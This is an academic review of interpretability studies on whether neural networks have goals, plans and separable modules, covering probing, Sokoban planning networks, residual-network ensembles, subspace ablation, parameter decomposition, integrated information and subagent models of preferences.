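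They trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the instructions, just before it began to reason in writing. Given these activations and a cell's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time, reaching 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, was right 39.1% of the time on the same grids. The cells that the neural network probe rated most likely to contain the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the correct ones, even in the largest grids, but it often got the walls wrong.

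Arghal and colleagues call the result a cognitive map. Its 75.7% accuracy is hard to judge because they give no baseline. In a grid with few walls, a probe that always predicted "open" would be right about most cells.

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded map to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. An accurate record of the model's beliefs should also predict its moves better than the real grid does, but 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the map, compared with about 87% in the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute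 this to their method, which picks a single most likely cell for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate cells, the map did better than the real grid, but more candidates also give any move more chances to count as optimal.

Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves. It had to output all of them at once, so that it could not work out later moves from its own earlier answers. Arghal and colleagues compare it with random guessing among four moves:

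| Moves the probe got right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The first five | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The written reasoning seems to make the next move easier to read and the longer plan harder. The map's accuracy also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Random guessing is a weak baseline for the longer plans, though, because agents in a grid tend to keep going in the same direction. A probe that had picked up only the first move and this habit would easily beat it.

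None of this shows that the model uses the map or the plan. To test that, Arghal and colleagues tried interchange interventions on pairs of small grids with the agent or the goal in different places, so that the correct moves differed. They copied activations from one run to the other at a single layer, one of the successive steps in the model's computation, and the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. Copying activations at every layer did change the move, but only at the tokens of the grid or at the last token before the answer. Copying at the grid tokens comes close to showing the model the other grid, and copying at the last token comes close to copying the answer. Copying at the end of the instructions, where the probe had found the map, had no effect.

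As Arghal and colleagues acknowledge, the study shows that a probe can decode information from the model's internals, but not whether the model uses that information. On Dennett's view, the behaviour alone would justify saying that the model is trying to reach the goal square and has some interest in keys. A representationalist would want evidence that the model acts on the internal state the probe found.

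### Reading goal-directedness itself

In an earlier paper, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera measure goal-directedness without looking for maps or plans. They call a policy goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to come from optimising some reward than from a random choice among all policies. A stricter version considers only sparse rewards, which are given in only a few situations, because collecting them takes foresight. They train a classifier to distinguish policies from the two sources. If both sources are equally common and the classifier gives probability p that a policy comes from the more goal-directed one, the policy's score is p / (1 − p).

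They couldn't apply this definition directly to a language model, so they used a substitute. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B further on maths problems, some on every token of a text and others on only one or ten tokens chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the one-token copies from the every-token copies by their activations. The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed the ten-token copies between the two groups, although it hadn't been trained on any.

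The classifier decoded something about how each copy was trained. But all the copies learned to predict the same kind of text, and it isn't clear why training on fewer tokens would give a model more of a goal. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have detected quirks of the training procedure, and they didn't test it on other kinds of model.

Xu and Rivera call their tests in a game about a taxi inconclusive. In these tests, the classifiers took the policies themselves as input instead of activations. In one test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They expected the classifiers to give these policies lower scores, but the scores stayed about the same. They suggest that the classifiers may have been measuring how often the taxi stays where it is. They also see a more basic problem, which is that outside toy examples nobody has a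 set of systems known to be goal-directed to check such a classifier against.

### Changing a network's plan

Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from reward alone. The network had no built-in model of the game's rules and no built-in procedure for searching through moves. It has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and it updates this memory three times before every move.

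Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Linear probes that read the activations for a single square predicted both far better than probes that read the board. The cognitive map lacks this sort of baseline, which shows that the probes on the activations weren't just working out the future moves from the position.

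The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five moves before acting, the decoded plan became more accurate with each update.

They then altered the plan in levels they had designed with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. A probe has a vector, or list of numbers, for each answer it can give. Bush and colleagues added the vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random vectors of similar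 size.

| What they altered | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, although their success varied greatly between sets. The probe's vectors did better in every layer, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan changed to fit the new route. The network therefore uses what the probes decode.

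Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another Sokoban network and found a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network often paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training encourages this. An observer who scored each move separately would count the pacing as wasted steps.

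Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read without a probe. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers per square, which they call channels, for a total of 96. They inspected the channels one at a time and found 59 that hold parts of the plan. In the simplest of these, a high value on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as left.

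They tested this by ablation, erasing what a channel had stored from earlier moves while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

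Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to force a different next move. Overwriting the plan channels worked in 88.1% of cases, while interventions based on probes worked in 82.5% of cases for box movements and only 20.7% for the agent's own movements. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict the plan, including channels that merely vary along with it. It can therefore detect a real plan without reliably showing where the network stores it.

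Because the plan is so easy to read, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace in the weights how the network builds it. Some connections place the first step of a route next to each box and target, and others extend a route square by square. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

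### From a plan to a goal

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimizer, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Nobody had an example at the time, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network qualifies because it constructs possible routes to the targets, discards those that fail and acts on what remains.

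The experiment by Bush and colleagues supports attributing a goal to the network. When they interfered with its route, it still got the boxes onto the targets, and Barandiaran and Rama require this kind of adjustment for an action to count as goal-directed. The network also meets much of what Okasha's representational account requires, since several of its channels mainly mark where the targets are and help shape the plan.

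But these interventions changed only how the network pursues its goal. A more direct test would be to alter the channels so that an empty square registers as a target, then see whether the network pushes a box there. This would be like rewriting a chess program's scoring code. Other researchers have redirected a maze-solving network that has several goals in a similar way. If the change worked in Sokoban, it would show that the network has something like Carlsmith's slot for a goal.

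There is also a question about what the network's goal includes. Every step costs 0.1 points during training, so the reward favours short solutions. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the plan channels don't reflect the length of a route at all. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because a shorter route connects to its target sooner and then suppresses its rival. By exploiting this, they could make the network take the longer route. (A separate output, which estimates how much reward is still to come, probably does reflect length, by counting the squares in the plan.)

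They describe this as a harmless difference between the goal the network learned and the reward it trained on. Whether it is a difference in goals depends on what counts as having a goal. For Dennett, a network that reliably finds short solutions can count as wanting them, at least in situations where treating it that way predicts its behavior. For a representationalist, the network wants boxes on targets, and its short solutions are a side effect of how it plans.

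These results may not carry over to larger systems. The Sokoban network's memory is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. Nobody has described a language model's pursuit of a goal in comparable detail.

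### Can a probe find a goal at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard think it is a mistake to look for goals inside networks. Two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal processes, and a single system may have several ways of pursuing it. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. A probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in some networks may therefore fail on another. They also argue that a goal lies partly outside the system that has it. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut traveling to the Evening Star is traveling to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same.

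Rajcic and Søgaard support the point about multiple realizability with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, and that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart by examining a network's internals.

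The experiment is too narrow for that conclusion. The classifiers read raw weights from many separately trained networks, whereas a probe normally reads activations from one network. Raw weights are hard to compare because reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Sorting points also probably doesn't count as pursuing a goal, since the network takes no actions to bring anything about.

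The best reply to the general argument is the work on Sokoban. Researchers decoded a network's plan, changed it and got the behaviour they had predicted, and they could then explain from the weights why this worked. Multiple realizability does limit how far a finding transfers between networks, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to relabel the channels for each of their four additional networks. But it doesn't show that a particular network has no internal state that represents its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite recordings from mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, and argue that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. That may be true of mice, but the Sokoban network does represent its targets.

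Their point about the outside world is harder to answer. If every target in training were a square of a certain colour, the channels that mark targets would be active in the same places whether the network pursued targets or that colour. Researchers could not use a probe to distinguish the two on those boards. They would have to change the colours, just as Langosco and colleagues had to move the cheese. Even then, several explanations may fit the same activations. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings.

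## Does a large network decompose into many smaller ones?

A network can have parts without being made of smaller networks. The plan channels in the Sokoban network have the distinct job of holding the route, but they would do nothing useful alone. To count as a network in its own right, a part should have a function we can describe without describing the rest, depend little on what the rest is doing, and keep working without it. These conditions don't settle whether the part also has a goal.

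Most of the evidence comes from ablation. If researchers disable a part and one function suffers while the others hardly do, the part is a module. This doesn't show that the part would work without the rest of the network. A car can drive without its headlights, so the headlights are a module of the car, but they give no light without the car's battery. To test whether a part can work alone, researchers have to remove everything else, which they do much less often.

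### Many paths through one network

In older image-recognition networks, such as one called VGG, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. A residual network consists of blocks that add something to what they receive:

output = input + f(input)

Each block in a residual network adds a function f of its input to the input itself, so if someone deletes f, the input passes unchanged to the next block. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have this structure.

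*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) redescribes one deep network as a huge collection of shallower ones. Each block in a residual network adds the output of a function f to the block's input, so data can go through f or skip it. Three blocks therefore give eight paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2^n. The main network in the paper's experiments had 54 blocks, which makes about 18 quadrillion paths.

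Veit and colleagues trained a residual network to classify small photographs, then deleted single blocks without further training. Deleting most blocks had no noticeable effect on accuracy, and deleting one of the few that reduce the image's resolution did only modest harm. In a 15-layer VGG network, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. They attribute this difference to the number of paths through each network, since deleting a block leaves half of a residual network's paths intact, while deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path.

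When Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks, or swapped blocks around, the error rose gradually. An ensemble, which is a group of separate networks whose answers are averaged, also gets slightly worse with each member removed. Deleting 10 blocks left about a thousandth of the paths and raised the error from about 6% to around 20%. Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop in performance, but the error had more than tripled. Performance fell severely once 20 blocks were missing.

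They also found that the long paths hardly matter for training. More than 95% of the paths run through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the signal that adjusts the weights comes through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. When they trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that it never used the long paths, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for a network trained normally.

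Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". Each member of a real ensemble has its own weights and gives its own answer. In their network, 18 quadrillion paths share 54 blocks, and each block lies on half of the paths. The paths also interact. Each block receives the sum of all earlier contributions, and because blocks are not linear, its response to that sum differs from the sum of its responses to each contribution.

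The number of paths proves little. As Veit and colleagues point out, we can trace paths from neuron to neuron through any ordinary network, including the VGG network that fails when it loses a layer. The real evidence is that the residual network tolerates deletions, which shows redundancy. If each block had a function that no other block shared, deleting it should have done noticeable harm.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, put the ensemble view on a mathematical footing. They multiply the contribution of each block F by a number λ and expand the whole stack of blocks as a series:

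result = z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F_j′(z) F_i(z) + …

Here z is the input to the stack. The first sum has one term for each block, as if every block were a small network applied directly to z. The second has one term for each pair of blocks i and j, where i comes before j. Adding a block adds terms of every kind. Dherin and Munn conclude that making the network deeper is mathematically equivalent to enlarging an ensemble.

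Because the number of terms grows so fast, the formula also predicts that the output of a deep network will blow up unless λ shrinks as blocks are added. In the paper's experiments, networks of 100 and 1,000 layers could not train with λ = 1 unless they had normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. With λ = 1/√n, they trained without normalisation and classified 89.0% and 86.8% of the photographs correctly.

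These results support the count of terms more than the idea of many small networks. Dherin and Munn accept that the paths share weights and are not independent. The pair terms replace the later block with F_j′, its linear approximation at the original input, so the later block doesn't process the earlier one's output as it would in a two-block network. The terms for larger groups of blocks are even harder to interpret.

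One of Dherin and Munn's results even suggests that the combined effects of blocks are important. With λ set to 1/n, which makes the terms for larger groups very small, the 1,000-layer network got only 81.5% right. They suggest that this setting may suppress those terms too much, which would mean that the better network relied on what its blocks do together.

### Divisions that engineers build in

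In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers divide up part of the network before training. Some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have a very large number of weights but use only a fraction of them at a time.

An expert isn't a separate network, even though we know exactly which weights belong to it. It receives activations from shared layers and passes its output to more shared layers, so it couldn't read or write a text alone. The design doesn't assign it a subject either. The router learns during training which experts to use, usually with a penalty for overusing some of them, and this penalty can work against specialisation. To find out how far the experts in a particular model specialise, researchers would have to switch them off one at a time and see whether different abilities get worse.

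In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) count mixture-of-experts models among the structural ways of dividing a network, which they say offer limited guarantees about function. They propose a test of function for networks that sort inputs into classes. The test is to cut a trained network into smaller ones that each score one class or group of classes, and then combine the scores into an answer.

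The component networks' combined answer must match the original network's on close calls, where a small change to the input would change the class. Two networks can have the same accuracy on a standard set of examples and still classify many of these inputs differently. The component networks must also differ enough from one another, and each must be smaller than the original. Otherwise, a set of identical copies of the whole network would pass.

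Transformers for language tasks largely passed the test, while vision models often failed it. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks have intrinsic barriers to decomposition. Their test comes closer than most to measuring whether a part can work alone, since each smaller network has to produce its score without the others. But the smaller networks may partly overlap, and the language tasks were classification tasks. A model that splits into separate classifiers for a fixed set of labels might not split as cleanly when it has to write text.

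### Damaging one function and sparing another

Neurologists have long used a standard called double dissociation to decide whether two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. Damage to one region must harm the first ability and spare the second, and damage to another region must do the reverse. A single injury is weaker evidence, because the ability the patient lost may simply have been the more fragile of the two.

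Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network can have modules even when most of its neurons respond to several tasks. Researchers often look for neurons that respond to only one task, and conclude that the network has no modules if most respond to several. Suppose that a network has two neurons, and that one task uses the sum of their activations and another uses the difference. Disabling either neuron harms both tasks, but erasing the sum while keeping the difference harms only the first. The modules in this network are directions in the space of activations that don't line up with the neurons.

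Saha and colleagues therefore look for modules at three levels. The strictest level requires each function to have its own set of neurons. The next allows researchers to rotate the space of activations first, as in the example with the sum and the difference. The loosest also allows them to stretch and skew the space, so the directions for different functions need not be at right angles. Functions that separate at a stricter level also separate at the looser ones.

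At each level, they train a transformation that sorts the activations into a subspace for one task, a subspace for the other and a remainder. To test it, they erase one of the subspaces at every step while the network runs, and measure how well it still does both tasks. They summarise the result in an index:

DDI = the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − the larger of the two unintended drops

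If the result is negative, they set it to zero. A high score requires both injuries to be selective.

They applied this to recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step. Each network had 256 units and had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience, with more than 95% accuracy on each. One task requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another requires reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus function to compute each unit's activation, and others used tanh, which levels off at both ends.

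| Type of network | Sets of neurons | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had found clusters of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. The index gives the same result when applied to neurons. Even the best division of the tanh network's neurons found by a search scored only 0.08. After a rotation, though, the two tasks separate in that network too.

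A transformation with enough freedom might separate anything, so a score at the loosest level needs to be checked. Saha and colleagues checked this using pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs never rose above 0.06.

Further checks used ten tanh networks that receive a noisy stimulus and have to judge either its motion or its colour, depending on a cue. Only the general linear map separated these two functions. Random maps allowed to stretch the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009 on average, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The table gives the networks' average accuracy after each ablation.

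| What the researchers erased | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| The motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| The colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| The remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Subtracting the larger unintended drop in accuracy (3.6 points) from the smaller intended one (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28. This is a strong dissociation, because accuracy could fall only 37 points before reaching the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

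The last row is the best evidence on whether the subspaces are networks. Erasing the remainder reduced the advantage over guessing by about two fifths on both tasks. Each subspace has its own function and works without the other, but neither works properly without the remainder they share. The subspaces also have no connections of their own, because both functions use the same 256 units and the same weights.

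Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion signal and the one that best predicted the colour signal. Each accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its signal, but erasing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Reading information out of one part of a network doesn't show that the network depends on the information in that part, and the same is true of the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model.

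This matters for the rest of the study, which covers vision and language models. The experiments on these models tested retrieval, although the abstract describes the models as dissociating "under subspace ablation". For vision models, Saha and colleagues rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles, and used these images to train a transformation that produces one subspace for content and one for style. They then checked which new images, combining 100 other scenes with 100 other styles, lay close together in each subspace. In Swin Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. When the researchers could only sort neurons into groups, the ratio was 1.1. The method largely failed to isolate style in one family of residual networks.

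One test on language models compared a subspace for grammar with one for meaning. On its scale, 0 means that both subspaces retrieve a given kind of match equally well, and 1 means complete separation. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, sorting neurons scored 0 both for sentences with the same grammar and for sentences with the same meaning. The general linear map scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning.

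These scores show that a language model's activations represent grammar and meaning largely in different directions. They don't show that the model processes the two separately, because nobody erased either subspace to test, for example, whether the model could still write grammatical nonsense. Saha and colleagues name this kind of experiment as the natural next step. Their method also starts from two functions that a researcher chooses, so it can test whether those two are separate but can't determine how many modules a network contains.

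### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start without a list of functions and split the weights themselves. A network stores most of its weights in matrices, tables of numbers that turn incoming activations into outgoing ones. They write each matrix as a sum of the simplest possible matrices, which mathematicians call rank-one:

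W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount in another direction, u. There are endlessly many ways to write a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one that meets four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the network's original weights.
- For any given input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
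- The output stays the same whichever of the unneeded pieces someone removes, wholly or in part and in any combination.
- Each piece contains as little machinery as possible. Restricting pieces to rank one helps with this, and so does a penalty on pieces that the network needs often, which encourages the method to separate unrelated mechanisms that have ended up in one piece.

The requirement about combinations rules out making one piece for every text in the training data, designed only to reproduce the network's output on that text. The network would need only one piece at a time and its output would be perfect, but the pieces would reveal nothing about how it works. They fail the requirement because leaving a few others switched on interferes with the piece made for the current text.

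A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token, and the method then tests whether the others can be removed. Because there are too many combinations to try them all, it removes random selections and also uses adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches step by step for the selection whose removal changes the output most. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions until the output changes little under either test.

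Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and back. The method had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, and the model needed 205 of them on an average token. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as much room, the number of pieces in use hardly changed. Rival methods that decompose activations used more pieces whenever they had room for more. The stable count suggests that the number of pieces depends on the model and not just on the method's settings.

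Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to punctuation and similar tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues altered the model's predictions of emoticons by changing the output of a single piece.

As in the recurrent networks, the pieces don't coincide with the units that engineers built. A transformer moves information between tokens through several attention heads, which work in parallel in each layer. Most of the attention pieces spread over several heads, although researchers have usually treated the heads as the model's natural parts. One pair of pieces directs attention to the preceding few tokens in several heads at once. Removing one half of that pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect.

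The decomposition is still rough. When the researchers kept only the pieces that the model supposedly needed, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. The decomposition also has limited resistance to adversarial ablation. The difference between the model's predictions and the original ones, measured as KL divergence, rose from 0.8 after 20 steps of searching to 25 after 160 steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition doesn't withstand such an attack.

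They are not sure that complete resistance should be required. An optimiser can add up the tiny effects of many pieces that hardly matter in practice, so the requirement could rule out good explanations. With too little resistance, however, separate explanations of the model's behaviour on different inputs may not combine into an account of the whole model. They leave open how much resistance is enough.

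A rank-one piece belongs to a single matrix and does one linear operation, so it is a step in a computation rather than a network. Any smaller networks here must be groups of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for joining pieces that tend to be needed together, but they rarely used it, because the single pieces were already interpretable. The method can't detect a group whose members act at different positions in the text.

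The 205 or so pieces in use at a given token come closer to being a smaller network. The researchers can remove all the others, and the remaining pieces still do the model's job passably. But the set of pieces changes from one token to the next, and the sets overlap. Of the two pieces that direct attention to recent tokens, the model needs one at 97% of positions and the other at nearly 100%. Each input has a small network, perhaps even several that would do equally well, but there is no fixed list of separate networks. The model is also small by current standards, and nobody has yet shown the same result for a large one.

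### What a system loses when it is cut

All of these methods look for separable parts. Integrated information theory instead measures how much information a system would lose if it were cut in two. If some cut would lose none, the theory does not count the system as a single thing.

The theory counts a component's state as information only if it makes a difference inside the system. Take a logic gate that switches on only when both of its inputs are on. If it is on now, both inputs must have been on a moment ago, so its present state narrows down the past. The theory measures this by comparing two probability distributions:

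cause information = the distance between P(past state | present state) and P(past state)

The same comparison for future states gives the effect information. To measure how integrated a group of components is, one finds the cut that destroys the least of this information. The amount lost is the group's integrated information, Φ. It is above zero only if every part both affects the rest of the group and is affected by it. In a feed-forward system, signals run in only one direction, so later parts can't affect earlier ones and Φ is always zero.

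In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Larissa Albantakis applies this to simulated creatures called animats. An animat moves left and right at the bottom of a small grid while blocks fall towards it. It has to catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide. Its brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, all simple logic gates. A program selected the most successful animats in each generation and mutated their descendants. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

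Albantakis compares two of these perfect animats. One has a purely feed-forward brain, so its Φ is zero. In the other, two hidden elements act on each other and form a unit with Φ above zero. The sensors and motors lie outside the unit, because nothing in the brain acts on the sensors and the motors act on nothing in the brain. In the feed-forward animat, Albantakis sees only "a cascade of switches", and any boundary around some of its elements would be arbitrary.

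Albantakis argues that this matters for goals. We can describe both animats perfectly well as trying to catch small blocks, but that description refers to a selection rule the experimenter wrote. A goal can mean something to the system itself only if the system has borders that don't depend on an observer. The integrated animat meets that condition and the feed-forward one does not, so whether something has goals of its own depends on how it is built rather than how it behaves. Albantakis doesn't claim that the integrated animat has such goals. Its two elements can form at most three mechanisms, and she thinks intrinsic goals would require an enormous number.

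Integration gave no advantage in this task, since only 6 of the 13 populations that performed perfectly had evolved feedback connections. In a harder version that required more memory, evolution produced more integrated brains. Albantakis explains that a feed-forward system could in principle do any task but may need many more elements, so evolution tends to favour integration when resources are limited.

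The theory is heavily disputed, especially as a theory of consciousness, its best-known use. A common objection is that it attaches great importance to a difference in wiring that need not affect what a system does. The two animats, for example, are equally good at their task, and anyone who attributes goals by predictive success, as Dennett does, would have no reason to treat them differently.

Integrated information theory can also give the opposite result to ablation. A VGG network's performance falls to chance when it loses any one layer, which suggests that the network is indivisible. But each layer depends only on earlier ones, so the network's Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for a transformer computing a single token, if we apply the measure to the network's diagram and not to the chips that run it. The recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues have feedback, so the theory could count one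 of them as a single unit, even though researchers can remove its ability to judge motion and leave its ability to judge colour almost intact.

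## Can any network be described as a group of subagents?

Researchers can also look for subagents without examining the network's internals. They observe what a system chooses and ask whether a group of agents, each with its own utility function, would choose the same way. The answer is nearly always yes, and for some kinds of group there is a mathematical proof. So we learn very little about a network from being able to describe it as a group of subagents. We learn more by finding the smallest number of subagents that would make the same choices, and checking whether anything in the network corresponds to them.

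### A committee with vetoes

In the forum post *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagines someone who prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and prefers both toppings to either alone. This person won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent person would make either swap if it were free. These preferences are incomplete because they don't rank pepperoni and mushrooms against each other.

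No utility function over toppings produces this behaviour. If one topping scored higher, the person would trade the other for it, and if the scores were equal, the person would be willing to swap. But a committee of two can produce it if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and both have to agree to any trade.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can reproduce any incomplete preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. (Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can end up paying for a series of trades that returns them to the option they started with.) Each member ranks all the options, and the committee accepts a trade only if no member loses by it. The smallest number of members needed is what mathematicians call the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

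Choices that depend on history can be described the same way. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can split "New York" into two states, one for arriving from Washington and one for arriving from Philadelphia. The traveller can't move directly between these states, so we don't need a preference between them, and a committee can represent the remaining preferences. Wentworth thinks this gives a theoretical basis to the old idea that a human mind consists of negotiating subagents.

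That claim goes beyond the argument, which shows only that a committee would make the same choices as the person, not that the person contains a committee. The argument also depends largely on the veto. Suppose the committee votes by majority instead. One member ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the last ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With enough members, majority voting can produce any pattern of preferences between pairs. So if we can choose the voting rule as well as the members, no behaviour could count against describing the person as a committee.

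Wentworth later changed his mind about veto committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza, where either of them can veto trading it for another. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth would veto trading mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell would veto trading anchovy for pepperoni.

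They can both do better with a contract. John agrees to allow the first trade and David the second, so that over time they get less mushroom and more pepperoni. To keep this fair, a lottery decides whether each gives up his veto, with odds that leave them with anchovy as often as before. Once they sign, they rank all the toppings in one order and behave like a single agent with one utility function.

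Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents with vetoes have an incentive to merge. They present the argument as a sketch and list several gaps. For example, the subagents need to expect the same offers, and they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could also complete the preferences in advance.

Two real people on a committee have a reason to sign an agreement. But if the committee is only a way of describing one agent's incomplete preferences, there is nobody to negotiate, and the agent may be able to avoid bad sequences of trades by following some other rule.

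### How many rankings explain a choice

The economists Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, worked out how many rankings we would need to explain any possible set of choices. In one of their examples, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Explaining both choices takes two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The switch can be reasonable, because a restaurant that serves frog's legs may also know how to cook a steak.

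Now take any number of options, N, and any rule that picks one option from every possible menu. Kalai and colleagues count a choice as explained if it comes top of the menu in at least one of the rankings. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough:

- Find an option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu.
- For every other option a, write a ranking that puts a first and b second.
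- If the person chooses some a from a menu, the ranking with a at the top explains it.
- If the person chooses b, the menu can't be the full one, so some option x is missing from it. The ranking with x first and b second then makes b the best thing available.

With 20 dishes there are more than a million possible menus, and 19 rankings can explain any pattern of choices from them. Since this is true of anyone's choices, we learn nothing about a person by finding 19 rankings that fit. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls to zero. It would therefore be informative to find that two rankings explain someone's choices among 20 dishes.

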